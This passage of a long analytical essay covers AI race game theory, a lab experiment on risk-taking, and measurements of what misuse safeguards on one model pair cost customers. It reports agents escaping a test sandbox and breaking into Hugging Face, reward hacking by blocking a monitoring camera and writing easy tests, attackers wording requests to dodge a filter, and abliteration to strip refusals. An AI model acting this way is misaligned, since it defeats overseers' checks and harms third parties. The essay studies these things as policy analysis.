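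Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. In the first case weak teams take more risk than strong ones. In the second the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a large lead it can afford to be careful, but with a small one it has to cut safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

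| Teams | Enmity *e* | Spread of ability *μ* | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In that case, doubling the spread of ability or halving the enmity between teams removes the danger entirely, and otherwise either change reduces it. Going from two teams to five increases the danger in all three cases here, although extra teams can reduce it when the spread of ability is wide enough and each team knows only its own capability.

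That last result depends on details of the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, analyse states racing for a dangerous military technology in which a lead in performance may raise the odds of victory without guaranteeing it. Public information about capabilities can lead rivals to compete less if it shows they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically if it shows they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is usually safer than private information, and that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. *Information in risky technology races*, a post about this work, warns against relying too heavily on any one race model, including its own.

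*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms increases the industry's total spending on speed and the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

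### Leaders and laggards

A developer's willingness to drop a restriction may also depend on whether it is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each try to be the first to use a technology that could harm both. Their technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster.

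If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it uses the risky technology. The shared risk then falls if the laggard draws level, because it no longer needs to take that risk to compete. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race. Runners who are level have reason not to cheat if they might get caught, and runners far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind the leaders may have a chance only by cutting a corner.

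In the model, making a risky version of the technology safer can increase the total risk. It lowers the danger from anyone who was already going to use that version, but may also persuade a state to use it in place of a weaker and safer one, an effect economists call risk compensation. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the total risk, and they begin to do so at a lower level of safety when enmity is higher. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a related model, suggests that risk compensation will probably be weaker when companies already operate close to the limit of what they can build, because they have less room to move to something riskier.

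For planners, a comparable improvement would be a better output filter on an unrestricted model. The filter would make that model safer to sell, but it might also lead a developer that had been selling a restricted planner to switch to the unrestricted one. Whether the total risk rose would depend on how much of the danger the filter removed.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models how hostile rivals can sometimes agree not to race. The laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The pact is self-enforcing because both sides do better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of winning are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is within certain limits.

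### When the fear of disaster cancels out

It might seem that developers would become more careful as the possible disaster got worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails when the disaster would hurt everyone equally. Two players are racing to deploy AGI, which has a value *V*. The leader pays a cost *I* to deploy it. With probability *π* the system is safe, the leader receives a share 1 − *S* of the value, and the follower receives *S*. Otherwise each player suffers a loss *D*. The expected payoffs are:

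- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

Suppose that deployment costs the leader 10 and has an 80 percent chance of success. Success is worth *V* to the leader and nothing to the follower, and failure causes a disaster that costs each player 100. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.8*V* − 30 and the follower's is −20. Leading is better than following if *V* exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects a profit only if *V* exceeds 37.5. Between those values, each player would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other deploy. Tan calls this range the suicide region. A worse disaster makes the region larger, because the upper limit rises while the lower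 limit stays at 12.5. If the disaster costs each player 1,000, the upper limit is 262.5.

The conclusion assumes that somebody will deploy. If *V* is 25, the leader expects −10 and the follower −20, so a player who is certain that the rival will deploy should deploy first. But if neither deploys, both get 0, so a player who is certain that the rival will wait should also wait. The size of the disaster then matters again, because it is part of the difference between −10 and 0. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND in which both sides can stably hold back if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says the two models differ because RAND's players decide before the race begins, whereas his are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate. Much therefore depends on whether rivals can believe each other's promises to wait.

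Tan's model also predicts restraint when the loss falls mainly on whoever causes it. In the numerical example, an extra penalty of 200 that falls only on the leader if its system fails raises the threshold for deploying from 12.5 to 62.5. Giving the follower 40 percent of the prize has the same effect. Deployment also starts to benefit the two players combined at 62.5.

A developer's incentive to restrict its planner depends on who would be harmed without the restriction. If an unrestricted planner breaks into its own customer's systems, its developer will probably lose business and may have to pay damages, which gives the developer a reason to keep the restriction. If the planner helps a stranger attack a power grid, every developer's staff and customers may suffer, whoever sold the planner. A developer that expects a rival to sell an unrestricted planner anyway then has little to gain from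 restricting its own.

Developers who think they are more careful than their rivals may hurry even more. Suppose a player believes that its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With a potential loss of 100, preventing the rival from going first reduces the player's expected loss by 10. This equals the cost of deployment in the example, so the player would rather lead than follow for any positive value of *V*. In this case a worse disaster does change the decision, by making the player move sooner. The same reasoning could lead a developer to drop a restriction that reduces its system's capability in order to stay ahead of a rival it distrusts.

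### People playing the race

Economists have run many laboratory contests in which people can take risks to beat an opponent. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) review this work and conclude that people often take more risks when doing so improves their relative position, when they are unlikely to win otherwise, or when the winner takes more of the prize. The results also vary with the contest's rules, the participants' gender and whether they have won or lost before. Few experiments include a repeated race in which the risky choice both speeds up progress and builds up danger, so Fernández Domingos and Han designed one.

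The main analysis included 338 of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

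The player who had gone further won 100 units, and if the players tied, each won 50. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. A hundred units were worth £2, and participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 on top of a fixed payment of £2.

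Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, significantly more often than the 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that a separate gambling task would identify who took risks in the race. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

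The payoffs may explain why a maximum risk of 90 percent deterred so few people. Consider a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins, with a 10 percent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99. Choosing Unsafe in every round reduces expected earnings to about 12. A single Unsafe choice is so profitable because a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize. Rival planners seldom compete on such terms, since a planner that is slightly better at adversarial work might win a few contracts but would not win every customer.

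The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers planned only after their predictions had failed. Among players who had just chosen Safe in a roughly even race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the type of regression they had originally planned, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the odds ratio was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to the opponent may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

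The evidence that falling behind leads players to take risks is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were reversed, and those ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment thus moderately supports the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but only slightly supports the idea that those who are behind cut corners, which Stafford and colleagues' model predicts for some races.

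The experiment also did not test whether competition causes unsafe choices. Every participant had a rival, and Unsafe had the higher payoff in each round whatever the rival did, so people might have chosen it just as often if they had played alone. The setbacks hurt only the player who suffered them, whereas Tan's argument concerns a disaster that both players share.

A game like this can show how people respond to given incentives, but not whether firms face those incentives. Participants played anonymously for about 20 minutes and had no reputation to protect. A company that sells planners has lawyers, insurers and repeat customers, and its managers can argue about a decision for weeks. They may also personally lose much more than a £5 bonus if the company falls behind. Above all, the participants had no customers, so nobody could pay extra for Safe or buy ordinary work from one company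 and adversarial work from the other. An experiment closer to the dispute about restricted planners would let some participants act as buyers and vary how much of the buyers' work the restriction affected.

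## Controlled measurements of what the restriction costs

The size of the tax is an input to the models of competition, not a result. A common reply to the displacement argument is that the tax is small, so few buyers would notice it and fewer would leave. Testing this reply requires two systems that differ only in the restriction. Comparing one company's cautious product with another's permissive one wouldn't isolate the restriction's effect, because the products also differ in training data, computing power and many design choices.

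### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and a few other areas. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but lacks some of the safeguards, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives scores for both on several benchmarks.

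The cybersecurity safeguard has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise misuse. The system blocks the exchange if the two results together indicate misuse. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, then answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

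Fable is therefore an unrestricted planner behind an output filter. When a request triggers the filter, the customer gets a weaker model that can still reason about attacks, whereas a broadly restricted planner would provide no adversarial reasoning.

At launch Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback, and that Fable performed about as well as Mythos in the rest. The filters also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and they catch harmless requests, so many of the affected sessions needed no adversarial reasoning. This inflates the 5 percent figure as an estimate of the affected share, *f*. But customers with a lot of security work may have taken it elsewhere, and leaving out their sessions would lower the figure.

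The loss on affected work, *d*, can be total. Fable made no progress on Anthropic's offensive cybersecurity tests when the company set the system to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8.

### What the fallback saves

With the fallback switched on, the loss is smaller. ExploitBench tests attack skills by giving a model a faulty version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that repairs the fault. The model has to turn the fault into a working attack and can earn up to 16 points for milestones that range from crashing the program to taking control of it. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points over 41 faults and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. The filter flagged 407 of Fable's 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns, and Anthropic concluded that Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such work.

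A customer whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 therefore loses about 48 percent of the Mythos score, compared with 100 percent when the system simply refuses. An ordinary customer's loss is probably between these figures, because Opus 4.8 got its score without safeguards, and Anthropic recommends that people with this kind of work use it through a programme that verifies who they are.

The loss has grown since June. Anthropic released the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September, and their *System Card* (2026) reports an average of 12.61 points for Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 still sends flagged security work to Opus 4.8, so the loss is now about 56 percent. It grew because the model behind the filter improved while the substitute stayed the same.

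### Ordinary technical work

The two forms of the model score about the same on work that seldom involves security. The table gives the percentage scores that Anthropic reported for each pair.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Pair | Mythos | Fable | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | None |
| SWE-bench Pro | Difficult repairs to real software | 5 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.4% |
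| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 5 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding tasks at a command line | 5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 4.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Scientific and engineering tasks at a command line | 5 | 45 | 42 | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | As above | 5.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 8.4% |

For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic also reports how often the filter intervened. Fable made five attempts at each of 89 tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through 20.9 percent of the attempts. If the other attempts went as well as they would have for Mythos, the attempts that Opus 4.8 took over account for the whole loss of 3.7 points, and they must have scored nearly 18 points lower than Mythos would have. In the buyer's calculation, *f* is about 0.21 and *d* is about 0.2.

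That loss is larger than the overall gap between the two models would explain. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent on the benchmark when it did every task itself, only 5.3 points below Mythos. Either Mythos is unusually far ahead on the flagged tasks, or switching models partway through a task itself lowers the score. Chance may also account for part of the loss, since the calculation divides one small difference by another.

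Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the September models, gives the same Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the system card. Mythos 5.1 attempted each of the 66 tasks ten times and Fable 5.1 fifteen times. Each score has a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap between the scores has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points if the errors are independent. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to about 10 points.

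Much of the gap may also be unrelated to adversaries, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes computational biology and Fable 5.1 passes flagged biology tasks to another model, Claude Opus 5. A restricted planner would not need to avoid questions about proteins.

Most buyers can't choose Mythos, so whether a loss of 4 or 8 percent matters for displacement depends on whether it is larger than the restricted system's lead over the rivals they can buy. On SWE-bench Pro, the filter lowered Fable 5's score by only 0.3 points, and Fable still led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by more than 21. A software firm that left Fable over its safeguards would have given up far more than it gained. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos led GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points but Fable led it by only 0.9, so the filter removed most of the advantage. With the 5.1 pair on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the filter removed about three-fifths of the lead over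 Opus 5, which has lighter safeguards, but Fable 5.1 stayed more than 18 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Long jobs and short ones

The affected share also depends on whether one counts sessions, tasks or single steps. ProgramBench gives a model a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can't easily read, and asks it to write new source code that behaves the same way. This work resembles techniques attackers use, so it often sets off the cybersecurity filter. In one set of Fable 5.1 runs, Anthropic found that a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72 percent of episodes, but less than 1 percent of all turns.

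Both figures can be true because the chance of an interruption grows with the length of the job. If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of setting off the filter, a 10-step job has about a 10 percent chance of at least one interruption, and a 100-step job has a 63 percent chance. Planners often work on long jobs, so a filter that rarely interrupts a chat may interrupt most of their jobs.

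The effect of an interruption depends on what happens next. A buyer may never notice if another model handles one forbidden step and the planner then carries on. But if the whole job stops, a tiny share of forbidden steps can keep a large share of the work from being finished. A restricted planner could face a similar problem with a schedule or design that depends on one adversarial step in the middle. It might leave a gap there for a person to fill, or it might build the rest of the plan on a bad answer.

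### Independent tests

Anthropic ran most of the tests described so far, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards are strong and reduce capability little. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the trouble outside evaluators had checking its results. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the change of model only in a separate log, so evaluators had to search there to learn which model had done the work. Customers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback.

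The evaluation company Vals AI published scores for Fable 5 both with the fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure. On the company's overall index, the scores were 75.14 percent and 74.92 percent, respectively. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent and its rank from second to 94th. A chemist who relied on the overall index would wrongly conclude that refusals hardly matter. The drop on GPQA Diamond comes from the breadth of the filter, since the questions do not involve defeating an opponent.

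Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long jobs with verifiable results. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks. They separated the tasks Fable did alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part.

| System | Tasks Fable did alone | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with fallback | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | not given |

Fable finished two points behind GPT-5.5 on all tasks together, but GPT-5.5 was already one point ahead on the tasks that the safeguards did not affect. The safeguards therefore widened the gap by at most one point. The tests also ran each model in its own company's coding tool, which may account for some of the difference.

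The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Fable's pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6 percent, and if these made up 35 percent of the total, the combined rate should be about 21 percent instead of 22. The evaluators may have counted some refusals differently in the two calculations. The test still supports the conclusion that diverted tasks went noticeably worse, with a pass rate about five points below the 23 percent for the other tasks, although the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

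Test scores don't capture every drawback of a restriction. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts and Fable's answers for 30 days so that it could look for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on those terms because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

### The safety margin

The refusals of science questions were partly the result of a deliberate choice. A filter has to allow some requests and refuse others that look like them. The commands in a penetration test that a company has ordered can be identical to those in a real break-in, and the text of the request may not show whether the company gave permission.

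Suppose a filter gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Ordered tests and real break-ins both score between 60 and 90, and ordinary debugging scores below 55. If the filter blocks every request that scores 60 or higher, it stops both the break-ins and the ordered tests. But an attacker might lower a request's score to 50 by wording it carefully. To catch that attacker, the developer has to lower the threshold to 50, which also blocks any debugging that scores 50 or higher. Anthropic calls this extra band of probably harmless requests a safety margin, and says it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

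Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply. The filter should always block these.
- High-risk dual use, which covers penetration testing, developing attacks on known faults and finding faults that other models can't find. Security professionals do this work every day, but the filter is meant to block it until Anthropic can better identify who is asking.
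- Low-risk dual use, such as finding faults that other tools can already find. The filter should allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin.
- Benign use, such as repairing known faults, reading logs or responding to a break-in. The filter should allow this, though it sometimes makes mistakes.

The hypothetical company with customer records in a database could therefore use Fable to repair its web server, but not to search for a route to the records, because that would count as penetration testing. The filter would allow most of the company's security tasks but block the one it needs to learn which repair to make. Counting blocked tasks would give a low *f* for this company, even though the value of the other tasks depends on the blocked one.

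Anthropic has also measured how often its filters block purely defensive work. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from earlier models and used a language model to pick out the entirely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5, which is a less capable attacker and has a narrower margin. This pattern suggests that filters produce more false positives on more dangerous models, which are also the ones customers most want.

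The same problem is worse in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked all work on toxins would have blocked that work too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and a later retraining of the classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. So a good part of the original capability loss came from a crude classifier, and better engineering could remove it. Anthropic still considers the remaining work, which includes virology and molecular design, too close to weapons research to release without knowing who is asking.

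Designers of a restricted planner would face a similar choice, because they would have to exclude some harmless strategies close to the dangerous ones to deal with the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The number of harmless strategies lost is unknown, but the wide margins around Fable suggest that it could be large at first.

### Restrictions inside the model

Tests of a filter can't show whether removing an ability from a model damages its other abilities. The buyer's calculation included no such damage, but the general office in its example would switch to an unrestricted planner if the restriction made the planner more than 1 percent worse at ordinary work.

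Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a restriction of this kind, a safeguard against helping rival companies build advanced language models. The first version of the safeguard altered the model's abilities while it ran. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, accompanied by signs of distress. The released version no longer produced the signs of distress, and Anthropic replaced it with an ordinary fallback within days. Anthropic published no comparison of the model's performance with and without the alteration, so the episode shows only that interfering with one ability can disrupt reasoning in ways the designers did not intend.

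Academic experiments give more information about side effects. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took models that already reasoned step by step and trained them further to refuse harmful requests. The training made the models safer but worse at harmless mathematics and science problems. Training on examples that reasoned their way to a safe answer lowered average accuracy by about 7 percent, while training on short, direct refusals lowered it by about 31 percent. Both losses are far larger than the general office would tolerate.

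The refusal examples probably taught the models to reason less, as well as what to refuse. If so, the result is a warning about one training method, not evidence that safety training generally causes a capability loss. Large developers mix safety examples with other training and check for such losses. Fable and Mythos perform about equally on ordinary software work, but both went through the same training, so comparing them can't show whether that training reduced their capability.

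Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to do less damage to a model's other abilities. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, filtering out documents relevant to biological weapons for some of them. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and caused no measurable loss on unrelated tasks. The filtered models were also resistant to relearning the subject, even after further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text.

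This is encouraging for designers who want to keep a planner ignorant of how attacks work. It supports the suggestion that a partial exclusion may be good enough in practice, and it gives a rough idea, for one subject and a small model, of how much work it would take a user to undo one. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it in the prompt, so filtering might not stop a user who already knows an intruder's actions. Filtering removes facts, but adversarial reasoning is a way of using facts, and it appears in chess books, detective stories and contract law as well as in hacking manuals, so removing it all would take away much more than a few documents about pathogens.

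### When the restriction helps

A restriction can also improve performance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found this with MONA, a training method that limits how a system learns to plan over several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to take an odd first step because it makes cheating possible later. Under MONA, each step gets credit only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of whether it looks like a good step towards the goal. The system therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick that the overseer doesn't understand.

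In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then the software itself, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its reward rose while the real quality of its code fell. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code. In another experiment, a simple simulated agent earned rewards for moving boxes, with a camera in place to make sure that it stopped at the right time. The agent learned to block the camera and carry on under ordinary training, but learned to do the job as intended under MONA.

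MONA earned less reward than unrestricted training but did better at what the user wanted. The same could hold for a planner that never searches for ways around its own monitor, because a plan that fools the monitor is worthless to an honest buyer even if it scores well. The MONA result is the best experimental support for the claim that a narrow restriction would sacrifice little useful capability.

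The benefit depends on the overseer, though. A chess coach who judged each move by how sensible it looked would never approve a sacrifice that only helps ten moves later, and a system trained on those judgements might never learn to make one. MONA should therefore reduce performance more on work where good plans look strange to the overseer. The experiments were also small, and two of the three involved plans of only two steps.

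### Estimates for narrow and broad restriction

The Fable results suggest that a broad restriction would affect a small share of most customers' work but cause a large loss on that share. If 5 percent of a general office's work involved adversaries and the restriction removed all of that work's value, the office would lose 5 percent of the total value of its work. A fallback as good as Opus 4.8 was on ExploitBench would reduce this loss to about 2.4 percent. A security firm with 70 percent of its work affected would lose 70 percent without a fallback and about 34 percent with one. The reply that the loss is small is therefore reasonable for the office but wrong for the security firm.

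These figures could be too high or too low for a restricted planner. A filter may stop a whole job because of one suspicious step, while a restricted planner could complete the harmless parts and would not need to refuse biology questions. But a broadly restricted planner has no adversarial abilities, so unless the buyer hires a specialist, the result with blocked requests (no progress at all) is a better guide to *d* than the result with Opus 4.8.

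There is hardly any direct evidence on how much a narrow restriction reduces capability. Fable's filters target attacks on other people's systems, which a narrowly restricted planner could still plan, and none of the benchmarks in the comparison requires a model to plan around its own safeguards. Few buyers want such plans, so *f* is probably close to zero. MONA suggests that *d* might be negative where the planner's score is an imperfect measure of what the buyer wants. The larger uncertainty is whether designers can impose the restriction without making the planner worse at ordinary work.

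No published experiment appears to have measured how much capability a planner loses when it is restricted. This would require training two planners with the same data and computing power, preventing one from searching adversarial strategies, and comparing them on scheduling with no opponent, defending a network, and projects in which a few adversarial steps affect everything else. The scheduling results would matter most for predicting a shift to unrestricted planners, since most buyers do that kind of work and a difference of 1 or 2 percent could change their choice.

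## What customers and developers have done

No company appears to sell a planner that excludes adversarial strategies from its search, so no customer has had the chance to abandon one. But customers have encountered output filters, and some have moved work elsewhere. Developers have tightened these filters, loosened them and occasionally stopped work on their own models. Most of the evidence dates from 2026 and concerns computer security, where these filters affect an unusually high share of work.

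### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, an intruder got into part of its internal network. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processes datasets and run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then took wider control of the machine, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Some internal datasets were reached, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

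The intruder was a swarm of AI agents, and Hugging Face did not know at first who was running them. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that they were probably its own. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its guardrails turned off, and that the model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR, which investigated the incident in August, counted about 1,200 agents in the test and about 700 in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

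Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The models were to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The team first sent the log to leading models through their developers' commercial services. Because the log was full of real attack commands, the services' filters blocked the requests, unable to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face did not name the services, but OODA Loop, a security news site, says they were OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

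This is the clearest known case of a safeguard causing a customer to switch, because Hugging Face tried the hosted models first and changed only when they failed. It also had an alternative in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released about a month earlier. But Hugging Face moved one job, and its disclosure does not mention giving up hosted models for anything else, so it split its work rather than staying or leaving entirely.

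Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". According to teiss, its co-founder Clement Delangue went further on X and called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which makes its more restrained official statement more persuasive.

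The refusal was also a mistake by Anthropic's standards, since the company classes responding to a break-in as benign work that its filter should allow. A more accurate filter might therefore have kept the customer. A broadly restricted planner could have put the log in order and listed the credentials, but it would have failed to tell decoys from real damage, because that requires working out what the intruder was trying to defeat. It might have returned a plausible but incomplete analysis, and without a refusal Hugging Face would have had less reason to try another model.

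Other defenders met similar obstacles. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the leader of a software team says Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's security requests, and compares this to what happened at Hugging Face. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO in June that Fable had passed his routine incident response and forensic work to Opus 4.8. Lee still got answers, though from a weaker model, and he did not say he had switched to a rival.

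### Researchers who use local models

In late July, several news sites reported that security researchers were leaving American models for open-weight ones. Two of these reports, *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) and an article on the French technology site Begeek, draw on the same interviews, which TechCrunch published on 23 July, so they count as one piece of evidence. The people interviewed acted for different reasons.

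| Who | Main complaint | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers known to Chris Thompson, head of the security firm RemoteThreat | Refusals that change from day to day | Move to models such as GLM |
| An employee of a smartphone component maker | Refusals, with no access to a vetted programme | Finds the tools almost useless for security work |
| Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security firm Crowdfense | Confidentiality | Uses hosted models to take programs apart and local ones to find and exploit flaws |
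| Giuseppe Cali, a security researcher | None that affects his work | Uses AI to understand code and build tools, and finds the flaws himself |

Only Thompson's account describes people leaving because of refusals, and it is second-hand. It also supports his own position, since he would like developers to open access more widely and punish abuse. He complains partly that responses are unpredictable. According to Antipov, even vetted users might get a full answer to a request one day, a shortened answer to the same request the next, and a refusal the day after. A researcher who can't predict the filter loses time rewording requests that it would eventually have allowed.

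Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that researchers have to try exploiting a suspected flaw to find out whether it is a real problem, because it may be impossible to reach in practice or matter only in a rare configuration. If a filter allows the search for flaws but blocks attempts to exploit them, researchers have a list of suspicions and no way to decide which to repair first. The user of a broadly restricted planner would be in the same position.

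Stagno keeps his work on undisclosed flaws on local machines for confidentiality, so he shouldn't be counted among those who left because of restrictions. Such a flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and he doesn't want it to leak from a cloud service or end up in a model's training data. He considers the vetted programmes patronising, but he would presumably still work locally if the filters were removed. SRLabs, a security consultancy, likewise says that the companies most in need of security reviews often forgo the best hosted models because they don't want to send out their source code.

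Confidentiality and safety overlap as motives, however. A customer who left because Anthropic keeps records of Fable traffic for 30 days left over a safeguard, even if the filter never blocked a request. Such records are more necessary for an unrestricted model behind a monitor than for a planner that can't plan attacks. If a restricted planner could run on the customer's own machines without monitoring, it might attract buyers like Stagno for the part of their work it could do.

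None of these interviews shows what share of customers leave restricted models. TechCrunch was reporting on how guardrails impede offensive security research, so it spoke to people whose work involves a lot of adversarial reasoning and had little reason to include customers who never noticed a filter. Many who did notice may also have had no practical alternative. Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, says that most security teams can't realistically run models close to the frontier in-house because of the computing power and expertise required. These teams stay with hosted models and accept what Talos calls the "safety penalty". Talos advises them to record how often models refuse, which would at least measure the share of requests affected. Measuring how many customers leave would also require following the same customers over time.

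### Models with their refusals removed

Some users want an open-weight model that refuses nothing. A recent technique called abliteration alters a model's weights to remove its trained tendency to refuse. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report, this used to require a senior data scientist. A free tool called Heretic now does it after two lines of instructions, sometimes within minutes. The head of one AI security company says a $400 laptop is enough.

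Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models when NPR counted them, compared with about 600 in 2024. The number of users may not have grown as fast, because one person with Heretic can produce many versions in an afternoon, and every new open-weight model is another one to alter. The models run on private machines, so nobody, including their developers, can see how many people use them or what for.

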